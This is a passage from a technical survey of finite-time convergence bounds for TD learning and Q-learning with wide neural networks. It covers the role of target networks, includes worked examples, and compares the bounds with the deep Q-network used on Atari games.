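C₁τ* log(T/δ) log T/(β²λ₀²T) + C₂√log(T/δ)/(βλ₀√m)

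up to constants, where τ* is again the mixing time and δ sets the probability of failure. Replacing the linearised network by the real one adds an error of order 1/m. The bound holds for the last weights, whereas Cai and colleagues and Xu and Gu bound averages over the run. For evaluating a fixed policy, β becomes 1−γ and a further theorem bounds the distance to the true values. The Q-learning theorem stops at the limit point, so the step from there to Q* still needs the correction for rare actions derived earlier. Ke and colleagues also prove a version for two-player zero-sum games, with a matching exploration condition.

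(The printed definition of the network divides by √m once more than the network in the experiments. With the extra factor, every gradient would shrink like 1/√m and λ₀ would tend to zero in any problem, so the theorem makes sense only with the scaling of the experiments.)

The step size requires knowing β and λ₀ in advance. Suppose someone overestimates the product βλ₀ tenfold, and progress is no faster than the proof guarantees. Each step then multiplies what remains of the initial squared distance by 1 − 0.1/(t+1), so after T steps it has fallen like T^(−0.1). After a million steps, nearly a quarter of it remains.

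### Why the fast rate needs finitely many inputs

Ke and colleagues assume that a single positive λ₀ works for every width above some threshold m*. With N distinct state-action pairs and sampling frequencies d_i, the non-zero eigenvalues of Σ are those of the N×N matrix with entries √(d_i d_j) K(x_i, x_j). If the infinite-width kernel is positive definite, the smallest of these eigenvalues approaches a positive number as the network widens, so the assumption holds. Ke and colleagues justify it in essentially this way, with m* polynomial in N.

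Cayci, Satpathi and colleagues (2021) had already objected to widths of this kind in *Sample Complexity and Overparameterization Bounds for Temporal Difference Learning*. They argue that if the network must be larger than the table, one might as well use the table.

With continuous states, the assumption fails because no single λ₀ works for all large widths. As the network widens, the eigenvalues of Σ still approach limits, and these limits add up to the average of K(x, x), which is finite. For the usual activation functions, infinitely many of the limits are positive, so they must tend to zero. For any positive λ₀, the limiting kernel therefore has a positive eigenvalue below λ₀, and so does Σ once the network is wide enough.

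The two-layer ReLU kernel of the four-state example shows how quickly the eigenvalues fall. For inputs spread evenly around a circle, the eigenvalue for an error that oscillates k times around the circle is

[1/(k−1)² + 1/(k+1)²]/(2π²)

for even k from 2 upwards. It is 0.056 for k = 2, 0.001 for k = 10 and 0.00001 for k = 100. Smoother activation functions, which the theorem requires, generally make the eigenvalues fall faster still.

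Even if λ₀ can depend on the width, the bound gets worse as the network gets wider. With continuous inputs and an activation such as tanh, m hidden units give at least m independent features. If the gradients have length at most 1, the eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so the smallest non-zero one is at most 1/m. The term 1/(βλ₀√m) is therefore at least √m/β, which grows with m.

A finite set of inputs keeps λ₀ positive but does not make it large. By the same argument, λ₀ is at most 1/N when N state-action pairs have independent gradients. The training term contains 1/λ₀², which is then at least N². Ignoring constants and logarithms, this term drops below Xu and Gu's 1/√T term only once T exceeds 1/λ₀⁴, which is at least N⁴, or 10¹² steps for 1,000 pairs. The width term falls below 1 only when m exceeds N²/β², which is 100 million units per layer for 1,000 pairs and β = 0.1.

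### An experiment in which the network is a table

Ke and colleagues tested the theory on standard simulated environments from OpenAI Gym, using two-layer ELU networks. They trained the networks with TD learning on 2,000 samples from a policy that acts at random 10% of the time. They made 500 passes over the samples in batches of 100, for a total of 10,000 updates, with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and decayed linearly. Wider networks learned faster and ended with smaller temporal-difference errors. As the width grew, the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value of Σ settled near a constant, which they present as support for their assumption about λ₀.

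The inputs weaken that support. For tasks with discrete states, the inputs were one-hot, so each state-action pair had its own weights. The i-th non-zero eigenvalue of Σ is then d_i times the average of σ′(w)² over that pair's m weights, where σ′ is the derivative of the activation function. As m grows, this average approaches the same number for every pair, about 0.67 for ELU with standard Gaussian weights. The ratio must therefore converge to the number of visits to the most common pair divided by the number of visits to the rarest, which depends on the data and not on how the network generalises.

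For tasks with continuous states, Ke and colleagues divided the space into a fixed grid and treated all samples in a cell as the same input, so the number of inputs was again finite. The experiments also did not include Q-learning, so they did not test the exploration condition or its effect on the rate.

### How smooth activations reduce the width

Ke and colleagues also compare the widths that different theorems require. Let ε be the target mean squared error, excluding approximation error. The last term of each bound determines the required width m. Xu and Gu's term falls like m^(−1/6), so their width grows like ε⁻⁶, while the m^(−1/4) term of Cai and colleagues gives ε⁻⁴. Ke and colleagues need ε⁻², which matches an earlier result for fixed policies in *On the Performance of Temporal Difference Learning With Neural Networks* (Tian, Paschalidis and Olshevsky, 2023). Cayci and colleagues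 state their results for the root-mean-square error, so the table converts them to mean squared error.

| Result | Task | Width | Samples | Width for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Gu | Q-learning | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻² | 10¹² |
| Cai and colleagues | Fixed policy, Q-learning | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻² | 10⁸ |
| Tian and colleagues | Fixed policy | ε⁻² | ε⁻² | 10⁴ |
| Ke and colleagues | Fixed policy, Q-learning | ε⁻² | ε⁻¹ | 10⁴ |
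| Cayci and colleagues, no projection | Fixed policy | ε⁻³ | ε⁻³ | 10⁶ |
| Cayci and colleagues, limit on each unit | Fixed policy | ε⁻¹ | ε⁻² | 10² |

The last column sets all constants to 1, including λ₀, β and 1−γ, so it can be used to compare the exponents but not to determine how wide a network should be.

In a two-layer network, the improvement from ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻² comes from using a smooth activation. Unit r contributes b_r σ′(w_r·x)x/√m to the gradient. If σ is smooth, moving w_r by a distance ρ_r changes σ′ by at most cρ_r for some constant c. The squared movements add up to at most ω², where ω is the radius of the ball, so the whole gradient changes by at most cω/√m. With ReLU, σ′ jumps when a unit switches, however small the movement, so the earlier bound on the gradient's change falls only like m^(−1/4). In the example with radius 1 and 10,000 units, that bound allows a typical change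 of 0.13, whereas a smooth activation with c = 1 allows only 0.01.

For deep networks, Tian and colleagues use the known result that the second derivatives of a smooth network are of order 1/√m inside a ball of constant radius. They compare the trained network with the best actual network in the ball, rather than with a linearised one. The difference between the two networks' outputs equals the gradient at some point between their weights, multiplied by the difference in weights, so it is enough for the gradient to change little within the ball.

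Their measure of progress is sharper too. The fixed-policy proof of Bhandari and colleagues used Cauchy–Schwarz to show that E[e(x)²] − γE[e(x)e(x′)] is at least (1−γ)E[e(x)²]. Tian and colleagues keep the exact value, which is

(1−γ)E[e(x)²] + (γ/2)E[(e(x′) − e(x))²]

The second part is large when the error changes quickly along the agent's path. Suppose a process switches between two states on 99% of its steps, and the errors there are +1 and −1. With γ = 0.99, the whole expression is 1.97, of which the first part contributes 0.01. The identity requires a stationary distribution and a target without a maximum over actions, so it does not apply to Q-learning.

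The resulting bound holds for independent or correlated data and does not require λ₀, but its dependence on the approximation error is worse. If the best network in the ball is wrong by at most a, the bound on the mean squared error contains a term proportional to a, whereas the bound of Cai and colleagues has a². With constants of 1, an approximation error of 0.01 could leave a root-mean-square error of 0.1.

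Tian and colleagues present their constant radius as an advance over Xu and Gu, whose radius shrinks like m^(−1/2). Most of this difference comes from how the two papers scale the weights. Xu and Gu's weights start √m times smaller and their gradients are √m times larger, so their ball would have a constant radius in Tian and colleagues' scaling.

Tian and colleagues ran simulations on three control tasks, Mountain Car, CartPole and Acrobot, and evaluated the trained policies for 2,000 steps, or 5,000 for Acrobot. Policies trained with a ball of constant radius clearly outperformed those trained with a radius that shrank like m^(−1/2). The scaling affects how to read this result, because in theirs the shrinking ball limits how far the outputs can move to about 1/√m, while Xu and Gu's ball does not. The gradients also changed noticeably during training. Tian and colleagues consider widths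 around 100 the most useful for their theory, since much wider networks offer little beyond a linear model with random features.

### A separate limit for each unit

Cayci and colleagues reduce the width while keeping ReLU. They use a two-layer network, independent samples and a fixed policy. After each update, if a unit's weight vector is further than R/√m from its starting point, their algorithm moves it back to that distance. The weights as a whole can still move by up to R, but no small group of units can account for most of the movement.

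This tightens the earlier bound on the gap between the real and the linearised network. If a share p of the units has switched, an ordinary ball of radius R allows a gap of up to 2R√p, because those units might account for most of the movement. With a limit on each unit, each of the mp switched units contributes at most 2R/m, so the gap is at most 2Rp. In the example with 10,000 units and a radius of 1, this reduces the largest possible gap from 0.26 to 0.035.

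A second gain comes from assuming that the network can represent the true value function at infinite width, which removes the approximation error. The expected temporal-difference errors then shrink as the predictions improve, and so does the effect of using a slightly wrong gradient. If z is the root-mean-square prediction error, the progress per step is proportional to (1−γ)z², while the effect of finite width m is proportional to z/√m. The two balance when z is of order 1/((1−γ)√m), so the squared error is of order 1/m.

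The assumption is strong because every unit must be able to reach its required position by moving at most ν̄/√m, with ν̄ below R. Half of the units are active at a typical input, so values as large as V need a ν̄ of at least 2V. With γ = 0.9 and values up to 10, both ν̄ and R are at least 20. With these numbers, the width condition of Cayci and colleagues requires more than a billion hidden units for a final root-mean-square error of about 3, even without its logarithmic terms. The bound is therefore unusable at practical widths, despite its favourable exponent.

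Cayci and colleagues' other algorithm has no projection. Its proof tracks the prediction error and the movement of each unit together. The error shrinks while the weights stay close to their initial values, and the weights cannot move far while the total error stays small. Noise also moves the weights, so the proof requires a very small step size and requires training to stop after a set number of steps. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1−4δ, and the permitted movement of each unit grows like 1/δ, which increases the required width. They leave Q-learning to future work.

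### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent analyses remove several of the remaining assumptions, though each of those below leaves out some part of Q-learning with a finite network. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs*, drop the assumption that the agent sees the full state. They treat the last ℓ actions and observations as if they were the state, and assume that the influence of anything earlier fades like (1−ρ)^ℓ for some ρ between 0 and 1. For rewards of at most r_max, the optimal value changes by no more than

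2r_max(1−ρ)^ℓ/(1−γ)²

With r_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5, this is 19.5 for a window of 10 steps and 0.02 for a window of 20. But the number of possible windows grows exponentially with their length. With 4 actions and 10 observations, there are about 10³² windows of length 20, so a bound that depended on λ₀ would be useless here.

Huang and colleagues train a deep ReLU network on data from one continuous run, whereas earlier neural analyses of partially observed problems assumed independent samples. They still use the projection ball and average the weights. Their algorithm evaluates the current policy, shifts probability towards actions with higher estimated values, and repeats. The target contains no maximum, so they do not need the exploration condition. They assume instead that the data cover the situations the optimal policy would reach.

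Two results for linear Q-learning avoid the exploration condition while keeping the maximum in the update. Liu and colleagues use a data policy that changes with the weights, and *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* requires the joint spectral radius of the update matrices to be below 1. An over-parameterised linearised network cannot meet this requirement as stated, because its weights can move in some direction without changing the output at any state-action pair. Every update matrix leaves that direction unchanged, so the joint spectral radius is at least 1.

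The subspace idea removes this obstacle. The updates of the linearised network never leave the space spanned by its gradients, so it is enough to check the spectral radius there. The four-state example would still fail the test, because its errors grow inside that space. Even when the test succeeds, the bound contains another constant, which measures how much a product of update matrices can grow before it starts to shrink.

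St-Arnaud and colleagues drop the assumption of a fixed dataset. Their equation for an infinitely wide Q-network allows the training batch to change at set times and has an explicit solution for each stretch between changes. The analysis covers deterministic environments, holds the targets fixed within each stretch and gives no rate in terms of width.

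## Wide networks with frozen targets

St-Arnaud and colleagues keep the targets fixed while the network trains on them, as most practical Q-learning programs do. Such a program stores a second copy of the network, the target network, and uses it to compute the term max Q(s′,a′) in every target. The copy stays frozen for a set number of updates, called a phase here, and then takes the main network's current weights. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) points out that the main network's update within a phase is least-squares regression. Q-learning therefore has a loss function to minimise, which it otherwise lacks, but only until the copy is next refreshed.

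### What one phase does

Let Q̄ be the values of the frozen copy. The output equation of the infinitely wide network becomes

dQ/dt = K·D·(𝒯Q̄ − Q)

and only the last Q on the right changes during the phase. If K is positive definite and every pair has a positive sampling frequency, the outputs converge to 𝒯Q̄ at every pair. The kernel and the sampling frequencies affect how long this takes, but not the result.

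If the data cover every state-action pair, a fully solved phase is one round of value iteration, which multiplies the largest error by at most γ. This holds for every γ below 1 and any number of actions. The wide network therefore behaves like a table when viewed only at the end of each phase.

With frozen targets and full coverage, only the kernel matrix K(X,X) has to be positive definite, where X are the inputs in the data. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) analyses infinitely wide networks without a target network, so the targets move continuously, and it also requires K(X,X) − γK(X′,X) to be positive definite. Here X′ are the inputs that follow those in X.

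In practice a phase ends before the fit is perfect. After a time t, the values are

Q = 𝒯Q̄ + E(Q̄ − 𝒯Q̄), with E = exp(−KDt)

Let ε be the largest sum of absolute entries in any row of E. The phase multiplies the largest error by at most γ + (1+γ)ε, which is below 1 if ε is less than (1−γ)/(1+γ). Achiam and colleagues' condition uses the same ratio to limit the off-diagonal entries of the kernel, but here the ratio limits only how much of the fit may remain unfinished, so any positive definite kernel can meet this limit with enough training.

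### The four-state example with a target network

In the four-state example, the wide network diverged under continuous updating. If we add a target network but keep the same network, data and discount factor, the frozen targets for v and w, the values of states 1 and 3, are both 0.9w. Fully solving a phase therefore sets both values to 0.9 times the old w. Starting from v = w = 1, both are 0.9 after one phase, 0.81 after two and below 0.01 after 44.

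A phase of limited length multiplies the pair (v, w) by a 2×2 matrix. The largest absolute eigenvalue of that matrix is the factor by which the errors grow or shrink per phase in the long run. With a step size of 0.1, it takes these values:

| Updates per phase | Long-run factor per phase |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.023 |
| 200 | 0.979 |
| 400 | 0.827 |
| 1,000 | 0.887 |
| Until solved | 0.9 |

The errors grow if a phase has fewer than about 163 updates. Phases of 400 updates shrink the errors more than solved phases do, so a longer phase is not always better.

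Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, proves a general result of this kind. If the update matrices of solved phases have a joint spectral radius below 1, all sufficiently long phases converge to the solution of the projected Bellman equation, but intermediate lengths need not fall between the two extremes. For a wide model with full coverage, the solved phase is value iteration, so the joint spectral radius is at most γ. (As before, one first has to drop the weight directions that change no output.)

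Lee also treats soft target updates, in which the target network moves a small fraction of the way towards the main network after every update. Under the same condition, the method converges if the fraction is small enough. In the four-state example with a step size of 0.1, the errors shrink if the fraction is below about 1%.

Models with fewer features than state-action pairs can behave differently. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) gives an example with three pairs, two features and γ = 0.8. Learning with one update per target converges for small step sizes, but solved phases diverge because each phase multiplies an error pattern by −1.011. In a second example of the same size, one update per target diverges, while solved phases converge with a factor of 0.946.

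Wu and colleagues also prove that if continuous updating is stable for small step sizes, then using any fixed number of updates per target is too. However, the largest safe step size may shrink towards zero as that number grows. A wide model with full coverage can't fail the way the first example does, because solving each phase fully performs one step of value iteration.

### A theorem for over-parameterised linear models

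*Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (Che, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proves convergence without assuming full data coverage. Its main theorem is about evaluating a fixed policy from stored data. The dataset contains k distinct state-action pairs, and the linear model has more than k features, so it can fit any set of targets on the data.

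Let M be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the k pairs, and let N contain the average feature vectors of the pairs that follow them. The targets depend on values at the following pairs, some of which may not be in the dataset. If the weights start at zero, updates only ever add multiples of the rows of M, so the values at the following pairs are always W times the values at the k pairs, where

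W = NM†

and M† is the pseudoinverse of M. A solved phase replaces the k values Q by R + γWQ, where R contains the rewards.

The theorem shows that learning converges if the step size η is small enough, each phase has at least a certain number of updates, and W has size at most 1 in some matrix norm for which the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. The condition on W holds, for example, if the absolute entries in each row add up to at most 1, so that no extrapolated value can exceed the largest value on the data. It holds automatically if every following pair is in the dataset, because each row of W is then a list of transition probabilities.

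For the row-sum version of the condition, Che and colleagues give a sufficient number of updates per phase,

1 + log[(1+γ)√k/(1−γ)] / (−log(1 − ηλ))

rounded up, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of MMᵀD. The factor √k is correct if all pairs are equally common in the data. Otherwise the proof needs 1/√d_min, where d_min is the sampling frequency of the rarest pair. With this correction, the formula gives about 1,900 updates for the four-state example, nearly twelve times as many as it actually needs. For 1,000 equally common pairs, γ = 0.99 and ηλ = 0.001, it gives about 8,700.

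Che and colleagues stress that neither width nor a target network is enough alone. The four-state example shows this for width, and the two-state example with a single weight w shows it for the target network. If each state gets half of the updates, a solved phase multiplies w by 1.2γ, or 1.19 for γ = 0.99, so w grows. A solved phase shrinks w only if the first state gets less than about 4% of the updates, which is the same limit as without a target network. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* likewise explains that target networks make the updates steadier but do not change the solution they lead to, and need not prevent divergence in a linear model trained on off-policy data.

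Che and colleagues tested the combination on a version of Baird's example with γ = 0.95 and all states sampled equally. Without a target network, the error grew by a factor of 1.12 per step in the long run. With one, it shrank by 0.38% per step, compared with 0.0019% and 0.00045% for two older methods that converge without a target network. They chose the settings by grid search and refreshed the target every three updates. The test therefore shows that very short phases can be enough, but it does not cover the long phases that the theorem relies on.

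A further theorem bounds the largest error of the limit point over all state-action pairs. Its statistical term is at least

√(log(2kn/δ)/c) / (1−γ)²

where n is the number of actions, c is the number of times the rarest of the k pairs appears in the data, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. For 1,000 pairs, four actions, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, this term falls below 1 only when every pair appears about 1.2 billion times.

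The results cover only linear models, and Che and colleagues name neural networks as the next step. An infinitely wide network is linear in its weights, so the theorem applies to it on a finite dataset. For a finite network, solving each phase almost completely is itself a problem, because the weights may have to move far to give similar inputs very different values. The theorem gives no bound on the width needed to keep the kernel nearly constant over such distances.

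*Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) covers nonlinear models and off-policy data, under regularity conditions and with a well-tuned refresh period. For linear models, however, its condition requires a solved phase to be a contraction already, and Che and colleagues show that the two-state example violates this requirement.

### When the next states are missing

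Frozen targets may not help even an infinitely wide network if the next state-action pairs are missing from the data. Suppose the dataset in the four-state example contains only the transitions out of states 1 and 2. The network can still fit both targets exactly, but the values of states 3 and 4 change only through generalisation, which moves w by 1.785 times as much as v. After the network fits the targets in one phase, the new target therefore moves by 0.9 × 1.785 = 1.61 times as much as v just did. Starting from v = w = 1, v is about −18 after ten phases.

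In the notation of Che and colleagues, the rows of W are (1.07, −0.72) and (−0.72, 1.07). W has an eigenvalue of 1.785, so its norm is greater than 1 under every norm of the required kind. In the original example, states 3 and 4 each had 5% of the updates, which was enough for convergence. A smaller positive share would also work, but might require longer phases.

Complete trajectories solve most of this problem, because each next state is also the start of the next transition. The last state has no successor, so Che and colleagues add an artificial transition from it back to itself with zero reward. The recorded actions also come from an older policy, so they weight each transition by how much more likely the evaluated policy is than the older policy to take the recorded next action. They normalise these weights for each state-action pair, so that every row of W is again a list of probabilities.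 With these changes, learning converges for any features, provided the model is over-parameterised and the phases are long enough.

The artificial transitions are correct if the episode ended there, since no more rewards follow, but they bias the values if only the recording stopped. For example, if every step gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the correct value is 100 everywhere, but a state that appears only once, ten steps before the end of a recording, gets a value of 9.56.

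For Q-learning, Che and colleagues restrict the maximum to actions that the dataset contains for the next state. With complete episodes, the values then converge to the optimal values of the decision process that the data describe. An action that nobody tried in a state is never considered there, however good it is. Allowing the maximum to range over all actions would bring back extrapolation, and with it the risk of divergence. (The theorem's formula uses the largest absolute value in place of the maximum, which would turn values of −5 and −2 into 5. The contraction argument also works for the ordinary maximum.)

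Che and colleagues compared these corrections on a small four-room maze, using data from a random policy to evaluate a human player's strategy. Training diverged with unnormalised weights, but the normalised ones reduced the training error to zero. The experiment provides little evidence about target networks because the target was refreshed after every update, which amounts to having no target network. The features also included a separate indicator for every pair in the dataset. These indicators increase only the diagonal entries of the kernel, which makes the model more like a table.

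### A formula for the infinitely wide Q-network

With frozen targets, the output equation is linear and has an explicit solution. St-Arnaud and colleagues derive it for a deep ReLU network that trains on a sequence of mini-batches. Let X be the current batch, t_b the time at which training on it starts, Q_b the network's function at that time, and y the frozen targets r + γ max Q̄. Then

Q_t(x) = Q_b(x) + K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ [I − e^{−(t−t_b)K(X,X)}] (y − Q_b(X))

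The last factor is the error on the batch at the start. The bracket gives the fraction of that error that training has removed by time t, and the kernel terms extend the correction to any other input x. When the batch changes, the current function becomes the new Q_b, and the same formula applies again. A program can therefore compute how an infinitely wide network changes during training without training one, although the computation grows with the square of the number of batches.

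The derivation assumes a deterministic environment, in which taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state. It also assumes that only finitely many next states are reachable, that K(X,X) is invertible, and that training lasts for a fixed, finite period. The formula describes the outputs for any sequence of batches and refreshes, so it does not prove convergence. It would reproduce the divergence if applied to the dataset without states 3 and 4.

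It also shows why fitting one batch does not solve a phase. Suppose states 1 and 2 of the four-state example have frozen targets of +1 and −1, both values start at 0, and each batch contains one state. Fitting state 1 exactly raises the value of state 2 to 0.918. Fitting state 2 exactly then lowers the value of state 1 to −0.76, which is further from its target than at the start. Each further round of fitting both states in turn multiplies the error at state 1 by 0.84, so the error takes another 31 rounds to fall below 0.01. If the target network is refreshed after a few batches, it copies values that fit only the most recent batch.

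St-Arnaud and colleagues tested the formula on DoorKey, a grid world where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and they added rewards of 0.2 for the key, 0.4 for the door and 0.01 for each step towards whichever of the key, door or goal came next. In the first experiment, the formula replaced the Q-network. The program alternated between collecting data and training on a fixed buffer. The training increments shrank over time and reset whenever new data arrived. The training loss jumped with each new batch of data, then quickly fell back to nearly zero.

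In the second experiment, an optimisation program used the formula to search for state-action pairs with extreme predicted values and added new ones to the replay buffer of an ordinary Q-network. The Q-learning programs were DQN (deep Q-network), the standard version with a replay buffer and a target network, and SQN, a variant that replaces the maximum with a softmax. The table gives average scores over 100 episodes on an 8×8 grid after 1,000 learning steps, with standard deviations in brackets.

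| Program | Without the search | With the search |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.10 (0.07) |
| SQN | 0.74 (0.24) | 1.02 (0.22) |

An episode that reaches the goal earns 1.6 plus small bonuses for approaching it, so even the best program often failed to reach it. Because the infinitely wide network was used only to suggest data in this experiment, the scores measure how much the search helps ordinary networks explore, not how well the infinitely wide network plays.

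The experiments also do not compare the formula with finite networks trained on the same batches and targets. St-Arnaud and colleagues instead refer to earlier comparisons of kernels and networks, so the width at which a real Q-network would follow the formula in DoorKey remains untested. The low training loss in the first experiment does not show whether the values were accurate. In the four-state example, the loss is zero at the end of the first solved phase, when every value is still wrong by 0.9.

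## The DQN network put into the bounds

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained the best-known Q-network, the deep Q-network (DQN), separately on each of 49 Atari video games. On 29 of them, it reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score. Its last hidden layer has 512 units, which is far from infinitely wide, and its discount factor is 0.99. For these values, the bounds guarantee almost nothing, and one of their assumptions would fail for DQN at any width.

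### How DQN differs from the analysed algorithms

DQN's input is the last four screens, each 84 × 84 greyscale pixels, or 28,224 numbers in total. Three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, feed a layer of 512 units. The output layer gives one value for each of a game's 4 to 18 available actions. With 18 actions, the network has about 1.7 million weights. Mnih and colleagues clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1, so every correct value lies between −100 and 100. Training lasted 50 million steps per game, about 38 days of play.

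| Part | Analysed algorithms | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the weights | Projection ball | None |
| Policy that collects the data | Fixed | Mostly greedy for the current network, with random actions falling from 100% to 10% of steps |
| Data for one update | One transition, either independent or the newest | 32 random transitions from a buffer of the last million |
| Targets | From the current weights | From a frozen copy, refreshed every 10,000 updates |
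| Step size | Set in advance, equal for all weights | RMSProp, which adapts it for each weight |
| Temporal-difference error | Used as it is | Clipped to between −1 and 1 |
| What the theorem or the program evaluates | Averaged weights, the average error over the run, or the last weights | A single set of weights, without averaging |

The missing average matters least, since *An Improved Finite-time Analysis*, the work of Ke, Wen and Zhang, already bounds the error of the last weights. RMSProp is a larger departure. It divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If P is the diagonal matrix of these multipliers, an update at x with error δ changes the value at x̄ by

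η ∇Q(x̄)ᵀ P ∇Q(x) δ

to first order. P depends on recent errors, so this effective kernel can change during training even if the network's own gradients stay constant. The output equation for infinitely wide networks assumes a constant kernel and therefore does not describe DQN's optimiser.

Freezing the targets doesn't turn DQN into value iteration either, because value iteration fits the target at every state-action pair in each phase. DQN's 10,000 updates per phase draw 320,000 transitions from a buffer of a million, which leaves about 73% of the buffer unused. The values at the unused transitions change only through generalisation.

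### The width term at 512 units

The calculations below set the theorems' many unstated constants to 1 and treat DQN as a fully connected network, so they give rough orders of magnitude rather than guarantees.

Xu and Gu's width term is √(log(T/δ) log m)/(βm^(1/6)), where δ sets the probability that the bound fails. With T = 5 × 10⁷ steps and δ = 0.01, log(T/δ) is 22.3. For 512 units, log m is 6.24 and m^(1/6) is 2.83, so if β is also 1, the term is √(22.3 × 6.24)/2.83 = 4.2. But the exploration condition implies that β is at most 1−γ, which is 0.01 for DQN. The table shows both cases.

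| Units per layer | Width term, β = 1 | Width term, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.2 | 417 |
| 10⁶ | 1.8 | 176 |
| 10⁹ | 0.68 | 68 |
| 10¹² | 0.25 | 25 |
| 4 × 10¹⁴ | 0.10 | 10 |

The width term's value of 4.2 is uninformative here, although a mean squared error of that size would be excellent for values near 100. The term bounds the distance between the trained network and the limit point, which both lie inside a small projection ball. The ball lets the linearised outputs move by at most L^(−7/4) from their starting values, where L is the number of weight layers, so the two can differ by at most 2L^(−7/4), which is 0.12 for DQN's five layers. Their squared difference is therefore at most 0.014 even before training. The width term falls below 0.014 only at about 10²⁰ units per layer, even with β = 1.

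The theorem does not apply to a network 512 units wide. Its stated minimum width, of order dL² log(m/δ), is about 15 million units for d = 28,224 inputs. The stricter requirement in its proof, m ≥ d⁶L⁵, gives 1.6 × 10³⁰ units. If the convolutional layers were treated as fixed, with only their 3,136 outputs counted as inputs and two weight layers left to train, this stricter requirement would still be about 3 × 10²² units.

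The training term is about 0.056τ*/β², where τ* is the mixing time, the number of steps the game's state distribution takes to get close to its stationary distribution. Suppose, as an invented example, that the distance between the two halves every 100 steps. With β = 1, τ* is then about 2,280 steps and the term is 128. With β = 0.01, the proof uses a larger step size, so τ* falls to about 1,610, but the term rises to roughly 900,000. For comparison, predicting zero everywhere gives a mean squared error of at most 10,000.

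### Large values and a small ball

If a game gives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the player does, every correct value is 100. Q* is a constant, so it is about the simplest function for a network to learn.

Within Xu and Gu's ball, the outputs can move by only 0.06 from their starting values. A typical starting value is 0.25, because each of the four hidden layers roughly halves the squared length of its input. The best approximation to Q* in the ball is therefore still wrong by more than 99 at a typical input. Its mean squared error is about 10⁴, which the theorem multiplies by 3/(1−γ)² = 30,000. The approximation term is then about 3 × 10⁸, while the error from predicting zero everywhere is 10⁴.

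Sparser rewards reduce both the error of predicting zero and the approximation term. If the game gives a reward of 1 only every 50 steps, the values average about 2. Predicting zero then has a mean squared error of about 4, and the approximation term is about 120,000.

The algorithm itself causes part of this failure. The factor of 30,000 may be pessimistic, but the projection keeps the outputs near their starting values, so no amount of training or width would bring them close to 100. A lemma in the same paper separately caps the outputs at √log(T/δ), which is 4.7 here.

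One could enlarge the ball by choosing a larger constant in its radius. To let the outputs move by 100, that constant would have to be about 1,700 for five layers. The price is a larger linearisation error. Let M be the distance that the outputs may move, so that the ball's radius ω is about M/√m. The network's gradient can change by about ω^(1/3)√m, the temporal-difference error is of order M, and the distance to the limit point is of order ω. Leaving out depth and logarithms, their product is

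ω^(1/3)√m · M · ω = M^(7/3) m^(−1/6)

Keeping this error constant requires a width proportional to M¹⁴. With M = 100, a mean squared error of 1 takes about 10²⁸ units per layer.

### The same game in the other bounds

Cai and colleagues leave the radius B as an explicit parameter, so their theorem shows this price directly. Values of 100 require a B of about 100. (At infinite width only half the units are active at a given input, which raises the minimum to 141.) For a target mean squared error ε, setting B^(5/2)m^(−1/4) equal to ε gives

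m = B¹⁰/ε⁴

This is 10²⁰ for B = 100 and ε = 1. At 512 units, the two width terms are about 44,000 and 21,000, and their sum is six and a half times the error from predicting zero.

Dividing all rewards by 100 reduces the required width, but only to 10¹⁶. The values are then at most 1, so a ball of radius about 1 is enough. But an error of 1 in the original units becomes 0.01, so ε falls to 10⁻⁴. Each tenfold reduction of the rewards makes the required width a hundred times smaller.

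The gain also ends at about this point. Cai and colleagues bound the squared error of an update by a sum with one term proportional to B³ and another proportional to B. The second term comes from the network's random starting outputs, which do not shrink with the rewards. Once B is well below 1, this term dominates, and the width required by the bound increases again.

*An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks* uses smooth activations. With these, the gradient changes by only about M/√m inside a ball large enough for the outputs to move by M. Multiplying this change by an error and a distance, each of order M, gives a linearisation error of order M³m^(−1/2). The table compares the three results for the game with constant rewards and a mean squared error of 1 in the original units.

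| Analysis | Linearisation error | Width needed | Width needed with rewards divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Gu, enlarged ball | M^(7/3) m^(−1/6) | 10²⁸ | 10²⁴ |
| Cai and colleagues | M^(5/2) m^(−1/4) | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁶ |
| Ke and colleagues | M³ m^(−1/2) | 10¹² | 10⁸ |

Even the smallest width in the table is about 200,000 times DQN's width of 512. A single hidden layer of 10¹⁶ units connected to all 28,224 pixel values would have nearly 3 × 10²⁰ weights.

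A constant function is also an easy case. Suppose two screens differ in only a few pixels and their input vectors are 0.01 radians apart, but one leads to a win and the other to a loss. In the infinite-width kernel of Cai and colleagues' network, raising one value by 10 and lowering the other by 10 requires a B of at least 352. The width B¹⁰ is then at least about 3 × 10²⁵, even though neither value is near 100.

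### How much the unstated constants matter

Setting the constants to 1 mostly makes the theorems' bounds look tighter than they are. Cai and colleagues give enough detail to check this for evaluating a fixed policy. They bound the squared error of an update by 56c₁B³m^(−1/2) plus smaller terms, where c₁ measures how strongly the data concentrate in thin bands. The resulting value error is about B√(56c₁B³)m^(−1/4)/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, B = 100 and c₁ = 1, this equals 7.5 × 10⁷ · m^(−1/4), so the required width is about 3 × 10³¹, compared with 10²⁰ before.

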